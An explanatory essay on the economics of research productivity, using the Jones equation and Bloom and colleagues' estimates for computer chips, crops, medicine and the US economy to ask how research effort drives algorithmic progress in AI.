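# Are ideas getting harder to find in AI? Researcher effort and the pace of algorithmic progress

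## What it means for ideas to get harder to find

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems partly by using more computing power, or compute, for training, the process in which a program adjusts itself to large amounts of data. They also find methods that get more out of the compute they have, such as a better network design or a better selection of data. People in the field call this second kind of improvement algorithmic progress. Its future pace depends on how much research each further step takes, a question economists have studied in other technologies since the 1990s.

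*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence on computer chips, crop yields, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort had risen a great deal and the rate of progress had not risen with it. Where progress had held steady, it was because more and more people were working on it.

In AI, the efficiency of training methods has improved at a fairly constant percentage rate for years, but the number of people working on those methods has also grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. We therefore can't tell from the efficiency trend alone what would happen if laboratories stopped hiring. Progress might continue at the same rate, slow a little, or mostly stop.

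### Effort, productivity and efficiency

Research effort is the total input to research in a period. For a country, that input is mostly people. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. In AI, effort also includes the compute that laboratories use to test ideas and to run AI assistants for their staff.

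Economists define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 10 per cent a year, and a decade later it takes 1,000 researchers to achieve the same growth. Research productivity has then fallen to a tenth, although the later researchers may be just as able and work just as hard. By this definition, growth always equals research productivity times research effort, so steady growth with rising effort always means falling research productivity. Because the definition uses percentage growth, Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

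Algorithmic efficiency, written A, doubles when the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance halves. If reaching a certain test score took 1,000 chips for a month in one year and 250 of the same chips for a month in the next, A has quadrupled. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe two ways of measuring A. Researchers can track the compute that successive methods need to reach a fixed score on a fixed test, or they can build a model that predicts performance from resources and extract one averaged figure for efficiency. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory. A single number hides the fact that a new method may save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one, or help on a narrow test and hardly at all on a broad one.

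Efficiency is still a better measure for this purpose than a raw test score. The equation economists use for research applies to quantities that eventually grow exponentially when research effort does, and a score capped at 100 per cent cannot keep growing that way.

### The Jones equation

That equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who argued that earlier models of growth through research clashed with the record of the industrialised economies and proposed a modified version that fitted it. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, it reads:

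growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × effort^lambda

Karnofsky's *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* compares innovators to miners, who dig up ore that someone else would otherwise have dug up later. Let A be all the ore a mining company has dug up so far, and let the growth rate be the percentage it adds to that total in a year.

Theta measures how readily a field yields new ideas. When theta is higher, the same research effort, starting from the same amount of past progress, produces more new progress. Theta is a constant, but its value also depends on whether effort is measured in people, dollars or chips, so the value means little by itself.

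The term A^(−beta) describes how past progress affects the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve. Ideas get harder to find when beta is above zero, much as miners must dig deeper once they have taken the ore near the surface. With beta at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. With beta at 0.2, a doubling reduces it by about 13 per cent, and with beta at 0, a doubling has no effect.

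The last term, effort^lambda, is the effect of current research effort on the growth rate. If lambda is 1, doubling effort immediately doubles the growth rate; if lambda is 0.5, doubling effort raises it by about 41 per cent. The usual reason for a lambda below 1 is duplication, when several teams work on the same idea at once.

The mining picture leaves out that researchers build on earlier discoveries, whereas one miner's hole doesn't help the next miner. The equation allows for this because beta concerns percentage growth. If a team raises a technology from 100 to 110 in a year, then once the technology has reached 200, the same team adds 20 units in a year with beta at 0, about 14 with beta at 0.5, 10 with beta at 1, and 5 with beta at 2. When beta is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers add more to the technology, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.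 Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the equation in an equivalent form that makes this clearer. Beta can therefore be positive even in a field where each researcher achieves more, in absolute terms, than the one before.

### Romer's model, in which constant effort is enough

The main rival assumption predates Jones's equation and comes from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), in which the output of new designs is proportional to both the skilled labour in research and the stock of existing designs. The growth rate of that stock is therefore a constant times research labour, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. This is the Jones equation with beta at 0 and lambda at 1.

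Romer justified the assumption by comparing two engineers with the same schooling, one working today and one a century ago. Today's engineer achieves more because she can draw on every design of the intervening hundred years. His model requires her advantage to be exactly large enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant, which he did not claim to have shown. He wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He thought that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question. He chose this form for the model partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that the opportunities were diminishing.

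Evidence that others later presented fit the model poorly. If constant research effort produces constant growth, rising effort must produce accelerating growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that if population grows exponentially and a fixed share of people work in research, the model implies that the growth rate of income per head should also grow exponentially. In the twentieth century it did not. Chip density didn't follow the model's prediction either. Jones later calculated that, with beta at 0, an 18-fold rise in researchers since the early 1970s would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, but it kept growing at about 35 per cent a year.

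The two models predict different effects when a laboratory hires more researchers. Under Romer's assumption, a laboratory that doubles its staff once and stays at that size permanently raises the growth rate of A, and a laboratory that stops hiring keeps its current growth rate. With beta above zero, a one-off expansion speeds up progress only temporarily. A ends up higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate is no greater. Exponential progress then requires research effort to keep growing. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place, and they point out that progress could slow if research inputs merely grew more slowly.

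### Steady growth and the ratio of two slopes

Steady growth means that A and effort both grow at constant rates, so both are straight lines on a logarithmic plot. The Jones equation then relates the two rates. Erdil and colleagues give the derivation in compressed form, and it goes as follows.

1. Take logarithms of both sides of the equation: log(growth rate of A) = log(theta) − beta × log(A) + lambda × log(effort).
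2. Consider how each term changes over time. The growth rate of A is constant in steady growth, so its logarithm does not change, and neither does theta.
3. The logarithm of a quantity climbs at the rate at which the quantity grows. Hence 0 = −beta × (growth rate of A) + lambda × (growth rate of effort).
4. Rearrange: (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of effort) = lambda / beta.

Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. When A doubles, the growth rate of an unchanged team drops by a factor of 2^beta. To restore it, effort^lambda must rise by that factor, so effort must rise by a factor of 2^(beta/lambda), or 2^(1/r).

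If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency still triples every year but r is 0.3, effort has to grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.3), about 39, every year. If r is 5, effort has to grow each year by a factor of 3^(1/5), about 1.25.

| r | Yearly growth of effort that lets efficiency triple each year | A team of 100, three years later | Yearly growth of efficiency if effort triples each year |
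|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39-fold | 5.9 million | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 2,700 | 3-fold |
| 5 | 1.25-fold | 193 | 243-fold |

At r = 0.3, a yearly tripling of efficiency would have to end fairly soon, because no employer could hire the 5.9 million people in the first row. At r = 5, the same progress would need fewer than a hundred extra staff over three years.

The growth rates in the formula are slopes on a logarithmic plot, and ordinary percentages can't replace them when growth is fast. For example, a tripling has a slope of 1.10 and a 25 per cent rise has a slope of 0.22, so the correct ratio is 5, whereas dividing 200 per cent by 25 per cent gives 8.

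More seriously, the ratio depends on what the analyst counts as effort. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count, such as the people on the leading projects, can grow far faster than a broad count of everyone doing related work, because it starts from a lower base. They also warn that a count of researchers can miss the contribution of growing experiment compute. If experiment compute has grown faster than staff, a headcount understates the growth of effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

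### Harder ideas and low returns

People often confuse the claim that ideas are getting harder to find with the claim that the returns to research are low. Ideas are getting harder to find whenever beta is above 0, but r falls below 1 only when beta exceeds lambda, which is a much stronger condition. If lambda is 1 and beta is 0.2, each doubling of a technology makes the next one harder, yet each doubling of effort eventually yields five doublings of the technology. The value r = 1 matters in debates about AI because it is a threshold in models where AI does the research, but ideas can be getting harder to find whether r is above or below 1.

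Chips have roughly those values. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year in chips and about 5 per cent a year in the US economy as a whole. Yet their estimates of beta, 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy, imply that chips are the less exhausted field. Research productivity fell so quickly in chips because effort there grew so quickly. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so when growth is steady it falls exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of r. Judging how hard ideas have become therefore requires comparing the fall in research productivity with the speed of progress.

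### What two straight lines cannot separate

The ratio of the slopes gives only lambda divided by beta. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, setting lambda and beta both to 1 fits as well as setting both to 0.4, because theta can be adjusted to match the level.

In their main estimates, Bloom and colleagues take lambda to be 1 and find that chip research productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year. When they set lambda at three-quarters as a check, it falls by 5.1 per cent a year. Dividing each figure by the 35 per cent annual growth of chip density gives a beta of about 0.19 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and r is about 5 in both.

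Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating lambda, beta and theta separately requires data on the growth of A and the level of effort for at least three periods, or four if the data contain random noise. If growth were perfectly steady, every year would give the same equation, so even a century of data would not separate the three parameters. The useful evidence comes from changes in the trends, such as when a field suddenly doubles its staff or loses half its funding.

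The difference would matter to laboratories that might stop hiring. Suppose efficiency triples every year with r at 1, and then effort stops growing. The growth rate halves by the time A^beta has doubled. If lambda and beta are both 1, that happens when efficiency has doubled, after about 11 months. If both are 0.4, it happens when efficiency has risen almost sixfold, after about 27 months. The two cases would look identical on the plot until effort stopped growing.

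## Computer chips: keeping Moore's law going with ever more researchers

Of the technologies Bloom and colleagues examined, computer chips come closest to steady growth. The number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern engineers call Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues call this number chip density. Research spending on chips also grew fairly steadily over the same four decades, which is long enough to compare the two growth rates.

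### Counting transistors and researchers

Bloom and colleagues put progress at 35 per cent a year, which is the slope on a logarithmic plot when the transistor count doubles every two years (the ordinary yearly increase is 41 per cent). They assume that this rate held constant from 1971 to 2014. If Moore's law has slowed, they argue, their conclusion is stronger, because the same research would have produced less progress. They chose the transistor count over computing per watt of electricity or the cost of computing because it is the original version of the law.

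Research effort is harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. The list includes Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out the early leaders would make research in 1971 look too small and its later growth too large. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also spent heavily on things other than chips, so they estimated how much of each conglomerate's spending to count from the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors.

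To turn this money into an "effective number of researchers", they divided each year's total by that year's average income for American men with at least a bachelor's degree. For example, a firm that spent $10 million when that income was $20,000, and later $50 million when it was $100,000, would have 500 effective researchers both times.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage rather than by consumer prices because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. Dividing by prices would make a laboratory with a fixed staff appear to put in more and more effort, and research productivity would seem to fall even in Romer's model. Dividing by the wage also partly adjusts for talent. If firms run out of the best people and hire weaker ones at lower pay, the effective number of researchers rises by less than the headcount. The adjustment is imperfect because the average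 graduate may also have changed as more people went to college. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead.

### Eighteen times the researchers, and returns of about 5

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. In the final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, Bloom and colleagues still estimated that the number of researchers needed to double chip density was more than 18 times the number in the early 1970s.

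Dividing the two growth rates, 35 by 6.8, gives returns to research of about 5. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years, a rise of roughly three-million-fold. Effort doubled a little more than four times over the same period, which again gives about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort.

Ideas got harder to find, but only slightly with each doubling. At a beta of about 0.2, staying on the trend takes about 14 per cent more researchers for each doubling than for the one before. Chips went through more than 21 doublings, over which these increases compound to about an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers.

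Bloom and colleagues plausibly suggest that firms kept adding researchers at this pace because computing is useful almost everywhere, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the extra spending.

### Crops and medicine

The other case studies show stronger diminishing returns. For crops, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the average yield per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues measure effort as public and private research spending in the United States, divided by the same graduate wage. They calculate it once for research on better seeds alone and once for research on seeds plus protection against weeds and pests.

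In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in absolute amounts, because American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950 rather than by a steady percentage. In one case, they compare the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year with the drug industry's research spending. In the others, they estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease. Spending by disease is hard to find, so they measure effort by the number of scientific publications on the disease, counting either all of them or only those about clinical trials.

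| Case | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | beta | r, if lambda is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
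| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 | none |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | – | – |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold | – | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | – | – |

The medical rows have no beta because the equation requires progress in percentages. Research productivity for corn fell by more than research effort rose because yield growth also slowed.

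Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in corn and chips, 9.9 per cent a year against 6.8, but the extra research needed to sustain growth differs greatly. At corn's beta of 7.2, keeping yields growing at the old rate after they double would require about 147 times the research effort, against 1.14 times for a doubling of chip density. Even the wider count of corn research implies a 23-fold increase.

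For cotton, whether measured research productivity rose or fell depends on which research is counted. Seed research grew 11-fold and its productivity fell, but research on seeds and crop protection together grew only 1.7-fold while yield growth sped up, so measured productivity rose. This is the only crop or medical measure in the paper's main results that shows rising productivity.

The productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. In 1985, each publication about a clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 the number was just over one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. A beta estimated from a field's first decade could therefore be well off for its second.

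### How well does the paper measure chip research?

Research effort is the weakest number in the chip case, and Bloom and colleagues tested it by counting it in several ways. Their narrow count multiplies every firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. This greatly affects Intel's count, because its share fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. A broader count includes all the research of specialist chip firms and applies the patent share only to conglomerates. In two further versions, they halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms that mainly make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

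| Way of counting chip research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and memory makers at half weight | 11-fold | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Broad, with conglomerates and memory makers at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The Intel row deserves little weight. Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so the growth in its research mostly reflects the company's own success.

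Bloom and colleagues cut their estimate of the rise in research effort from 78-fold in a January 2017 draft to 18-fold in the published paper. The draft also gave alternatives between 25-fold and 1,382-fold. When they wrote it, they had not yet worked out how to separate the chip research of IBM, AT&T and other conglomerates from the rest of those companies' spending. They later used patents to do this, and the rise shrank because the estimate for 1971 evidently became much larger, with Intel's share of it dropping from 2.7 to 0.4 per cent. Even a 78-fold rise would put r at about 3.5.

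In 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, a group of writers outside academic economics, published the most detailed criticism of the input measure. Their paper, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, sets out four adjustments that together would erase the result.

They begin with the paper's own narrow count, which lowers the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. They then suppose that only half of the remaining semiconductor research in 2014 concerned transistor density, since firms now also work on solar cells, sensors and other devices, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next they suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the most gifted people moved into software, and that each researcher therefore produced a quarter as many ideas. Effective effort would then be the same in 2014 as in 1971. Finally, they suppose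 that ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to develop an idea and get it into production, which would mean that finding ideas has become twice as easy.

The first adjustment, discarding research unrelated to semiconductors, is reasonable, and Bloom and colleagues had already made it. No data support the factor of two in the second. The closest test in the paper halves the weight of conglomerates and memory makers, and it raised the narrow estimate from 8-fold to 11-fold instead of lowering it. That can only happen if those firms did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014. The test is incomplete, though, because it does not isolate work on solar cells or sensors within a firm.

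The talent argument raises a real problem with dividing by wages, which accounts for a decline in ability only if pay tracks what researchers produce. Guzey and colleagues argue that research pay varies far less than research output. They give the example of Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple. Hewlett-Packard paid him about $25,000 in 1976, when the average for men with a four-year degree was $20,516, although he was surely worth more than 1.2 ordinary engineers. But the fourfold loss is a guess, based on studies of mathematically gifted young people in which the very top group was about six times as likely as a slightly lower group to later earn a patent. Guzey and colleagues offer no measurement showing that the ability of chip researchers fell by half a percentile point.

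Ageing firms are a different kind of explanation. If bureaucracy halves what a researcher achieves, the industry still employs that researcher, so research productivity really has fallen, but because of bad organisation rather than a shortage of easy ideas. In the Jones equation, this would lower theta, and an analyst who assumed a constant theta would overestimate beta.

Guzey and colleagues present the calculation as hypothetical and consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers behind each doubling stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

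If this criticism is right and research effort grew by less than Bloom and colleagues thought, then each doubling of effort produced more doublings of density, and r is higher than 5. A 4-fold rise in effort would put r at about 11. For r to be as low as 1, effort would have had to grow as much as density did, about three-million-fold, and none of the counts comes close to that. The estimate of 5 could be off by a factor of two or so in either direction, but the evidence that r is well above 1 in chips is strong.

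### Is constant percentage growth a strange baseline?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to the comparison itself. He counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would take them to 64 million times the original density, whereas the first took them only to twice the original. He found it odd that anyone would be surprised if the later doubling took 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the early draft he was quoting. He thought exponential growth should not "always be our instinctive default" merely because economists find such models easy to write down.

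Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage.

The Jones equation is consistent with both observations, since a beta between 0 and 1 means that as chips improve, absolute gains per researcher grow while percentage gains shrink. The 18-fold fall in percentage terms and the enormous rise in transistors per researcher therefore describe the same record. DeLong's complaint about the word "harder" is fair, because most readers would not apply it to people who achieve vastly more than their predecessors.

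There are still good reasons to use percentages. Testing Romer's model requires them, because it predicts percentage growth. In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues also say that ideas have no natural unit, and that they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. Most importantly for forecasting, the choice of unit doesn't change how many people the next doubling will take. Guzey and colleagues accept this, writing that only the number of researchers and the growth rate matter if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth.

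The unit also matters less outside chips. Corn has a beta far above 1, so a researcher in 2009 added less to yields than one in 1969, whether measured in bushels per acre or as a percentage. The medical cases already use absolute amounts, and productivity fell there too. Guzey and colleagues can reverse the medical result only by assuming that each extra year of life expectancy takes more ideas than the one before, in which case medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. They are right, though, that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent in using percentages for crop yields and absolute amounts for life expectancy, since both rose in a roughly straight line.

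### What kept the line straight

Anyone who extended the Moore's law line in 1980 or 1995 would have made an excellent forecast, but it would have depended on the industry continuing to raise its research effort by nearly 7 per cent a year, which the chart doesn't show. Bloom and colleagues note that many in the field treat the doubling as a target for research programmes. If so, the trend has been steady partly because physics allowed it and partly because firms spent whatever it took to stay on it.

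With lambda at 1 and beta at 0.19, the fitted equation gives a rough estimate of how much the extra researchers contributed. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and doubling it would by then have taken nearly eight years.

The slowdown would also have been hard to spot at first, because beta is so low in chips that growth declines slowly when effort stops rising. Five years after the freeze, a doubling would have taken about 2.7 years instead of 2, and someone looking at a scatter plot of transistor counts could easily have mistaken the change for noise.

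## The United States economy: harder ideas or another cause?

Easy improvements to one product, such as chips, can run short while inventors find new ones in other fields. Factories, for example, moved from steam to electric power and later adopted semiconductors. If new fields open fast enough, research could get harder within every field and still be as productive as ever overall. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured the American economy as a whole. They found much lower returns to research there than in chips, but the evidence is thinner and economists disagree about the cause.

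### Measuring technology across an economy

Economists usually measure an economy's technology by its total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. They calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. Suppose output rises by 3.5 per cent in a year, while hours worked rise by 1 per cent and the stock of machines and buildings by 4 per cent. If workers receive two-thirds of national income and owners of capital one-third, labour contributes 0.67 percentage points of the growth and capital 1.33. The remaining 1.5 points are growth in total factor productivity, which includes the effects of better technology and of anything else that lets the same workers and machines produce more.

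Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing national investment in intellectual property by graduate wages, as they did for chips. This investment is mostly research spending but also covers software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower productivity growth accounts for the rest, less than a factor of two. At this pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same growth rate. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States.

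Erdil and colleagues calculate that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which puts r at about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate a beta of 3.1 with lambda set to 1, which puts r at about 0.32. Doubling the economy's productivity takes about 13 times the research effort if r is 0.27 and about 9 times if it is 0.32, while doubling chip density takes 1.14 times.

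Defenders of Romer's model responded to aggregate figures like these by arguing that the number of products may grow with the economy, so that each product keeps a constant team and a constant rate of improvement. Bloom and colleagues tested this on American companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015, using growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of new ideas. Research effort inside the average firm grew by between 2.4 and 8.8 per cent a year, depending on the sample, while research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year. Their estimates of beta for firms run from 0.9 to 1.8, well below the figure for the economy. These data are rough, since a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank.

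### What 67 yearly figures can show

Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the national figures with a version of the Jones equation that allows for random fluctuations, because the plain equation cannot produce a fall in productivity such as the one in the United States between 1976 and 1983. The parameter values that made the observed series most probable were a lambda of 1.33 and a beta of 5.42, which give an r of about 0.25. When they repeated the fit on 100 artificial samples and kept those with lambda above zero, the median estimate of r was again 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

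The separate values of lambda and beta are much less reliable. Productivity and research effort both climbed fairly smoothly for two generations, and the correlation between them is 0.974. A correlation of 1 would make it impossible to tell lambda from beta. Under the rule of thumb Erdil and colleagues use, the number of observations is multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation, which here is about 0.05. The 67 yearly figures are therefore worth about 3 observations for separating lambda from beta.

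Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the data could rule out a lambda of zero, meaning that research effort had no effect, and found that it could not. If effort had no effect, chance would still produce an improvement in fit at least as large as the one they found about 13 per cent of the time (p = 0.13), above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. They conclude that anyone who thinks a growing number of researchers drove American productivity must believe it for independent reasons, and that their result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' earlier criticism of how the paper measures effort.

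The test has too little information to show that research effort is irrelevant. The standard error on lambda is about 0.85, so even if lambda were truly 1, the estimate would differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level only about one time in five. The data cannot rule out a lambda of 2 either. A lambda of zero is also very hard to believe, because it would mean that American productivity would have followed the same path if research had stayed at its 1948 level, roughly a thirtieth of the 2014 level.

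Some of the independent evidence comes from individual firms. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of records on all American firms that patent. It finds that the response of patents to research spending has held steady or strengthened, and that firms whose patenting grows faster also see faster growth in output per worker. Successful firms can afford more research, so some of this relationship may reflect growth leading to research. Still, comparing many firms gives better evidence that effort matters than the single national series could.

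The estimate of r therefore depends on the assumption that extra research effort raises productivity, which the national data alone cannot establish. If that assumption is right, r is around a quarter to a third, and ideas have become much harder to find in the sense of the Jones equation.

### Does productivity track invention?

Guzey and colleagues argue against using total factor productivity, the other half of the ratio, to measure innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real income per person had doubled. The measure also misses the benefits of free products. When Wikipedia replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy, national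 output lost those sales, although readers gained a far larger encyclopedia.

Productivity figures also depend on the model behind them. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates for China after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent growth a year and another close to zero. The estimates differ largely because their creators disagree about the size of the Chinese economy in 1978. American output data are less controversial.

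These are good reasons to distrust productivity growth over a single decade, but over 66 years the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Suppose American productivity in 2014 was really twice the measured level. Growth since 1948 would then have been about 2.5 per cent a year, and r would be about 0.48. For r to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise as much as research effort did, nearly 30-fold instead of the measured two and a half times.

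Guzey and colleagues also observe that American productivity has grown linearly since 1950, not exponentially. In their 2021 reply, Bloom and colleagues say this reinforces their point, because if linear progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress must be harder still. Romer, who developed the rival model, conceded in a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote that Jones was right that the long-run record requires some kind of diminishing returns or another constraint on discovery.

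### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, accept that ideas are getting harder to find but think economists have overestimated how much. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers would be less able on average and would contribute less, even if ideas were as easy to find as before.

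They infer research ability from pay because nobody measures it directly. Their main source is a national survey of graduates that records what people do at work, which they extend back to 1960 with census data. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are weaker than its average member. They also cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes.

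From these data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. They attribute the fall to the growth of higher education. Many more people now go to college, so laboratories hire from a less selective pool of graduates. The share of graduates who go into research has declined, which offset the fall slightly.

Dividing research spending by graduate wages doesn't correct for this kind of decline. When the average graduate becomes weaker too, graduate wages fall along with researchers' pay, so the result is close to a headcount.

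The decline in ability is transitional, since it stops once the share of workers in research stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu find that removing it multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85 in the class of growth models that includes the Jones equation, an increase of about half a percentage point a year. Applying the same factor to an r of 0.27 would give 0.5. A cruder calculation with the national effort series raises r only to about 0.36. It treats the 49 per cent fall in ability over 57 years as about 1.2 per cent a year and subtracts that from effort growth of 5.15 per cent.

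The data on people who change jobs begin in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends on a model that assumes ability follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. If research pay varies less than research output, as Guzey and colleagues argue, then pay understates the gap between the best researchers and the rest, and ability may have fallen further than estimated. Either way, dilution looks like a real part of the decline, but too small a part to bring r near 1.

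### Good ideas that don't spread

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that Bloom and colleagues measure invention and adoption together. If plant breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate, and the calculation would make the breeders look unproductive.

The essay relies mainly on an earlier version of the work by Fort and colleagues, who count patents to measure ideas before they reach the market. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 per cent since 1977. The figures vary so much between firms that the rise is uncertain, but they show no sign of a steep fall. To check that firms weren't just patenting smaller inventions, the researchers also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Firms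 now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

Something else must then have weakened growth. According to an Asterisk essay, Decker and colleagues (2017) found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones, which lowers national productivity growth. Akcigit and Ates (2020) attributed almost all of a related decline in competition to lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders. Nobody has a clear explanation, according to the essay, though market power, regulation and poor financing are all candidates.

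Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that some productivity growth may come from changes in how resources are allocated, but say reasonable corrections for this would not change their basic result. They also note that established firms may be shifting to defensive research, which protects their market position without improving much.

Over the long run, the size of the decline favours harder ideas over less efficient markets as the explanation. If inventions had kept pace with research effort since the 1930s, which is further back than the patent study goes, the country would have been producing 23 times as many by the 2000s, and each would have had to contribute 41 times less to growth. The loss of market efficiency that Decker and colleagues describe could explain a slowdown in growth, but that slowdown accounts for less than a factor of two. Between the 1980s and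 the 2000s, however, national research productivity fell only 1.7-fold, and sluggish markets might plausibly account for that.

Patents are also an awkward unit because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, changes in patent law can move the counts without any change in research. And even if the number of patents per research dollar is constant, beta can be above zero if each patent adds a smaller percentage to productivity than the last one did. The findings of Fort and colleagues may point that way. They report a steady relationship between the growth of a firm's patenting and the growth of its productivity, so on its face a firm must keep increasing its patenting to keep its productivity growing, which is close to what Jones would predict. The Asterisk essay treats the falling stock-market value of the average patent as a sign that markets reward good technology less, but the value would also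 fall if inventions had become less useful.

The patent evidence does undermine the idea that laboratories are spending more and inventing less. Researchers seem to produce at least as many patentable inventions per dollar as they did in the 1970s. Fort and colleagues find that the decline is in the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents, which the Jones equation has no separate term for.

### More to learn before starting

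Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the equation) offered another explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). He argued that researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of his work, he documented that the age at which inventors filed their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

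Late starts alone would not reduce output per scientist much. If scientists retire at 65, starting independent work at 30 instead of 25 shortens their careers by an eighth. Specialisation probably reduces output per scientist more, because people who each master a narrower part of a subject need more colleagues to finish a project.

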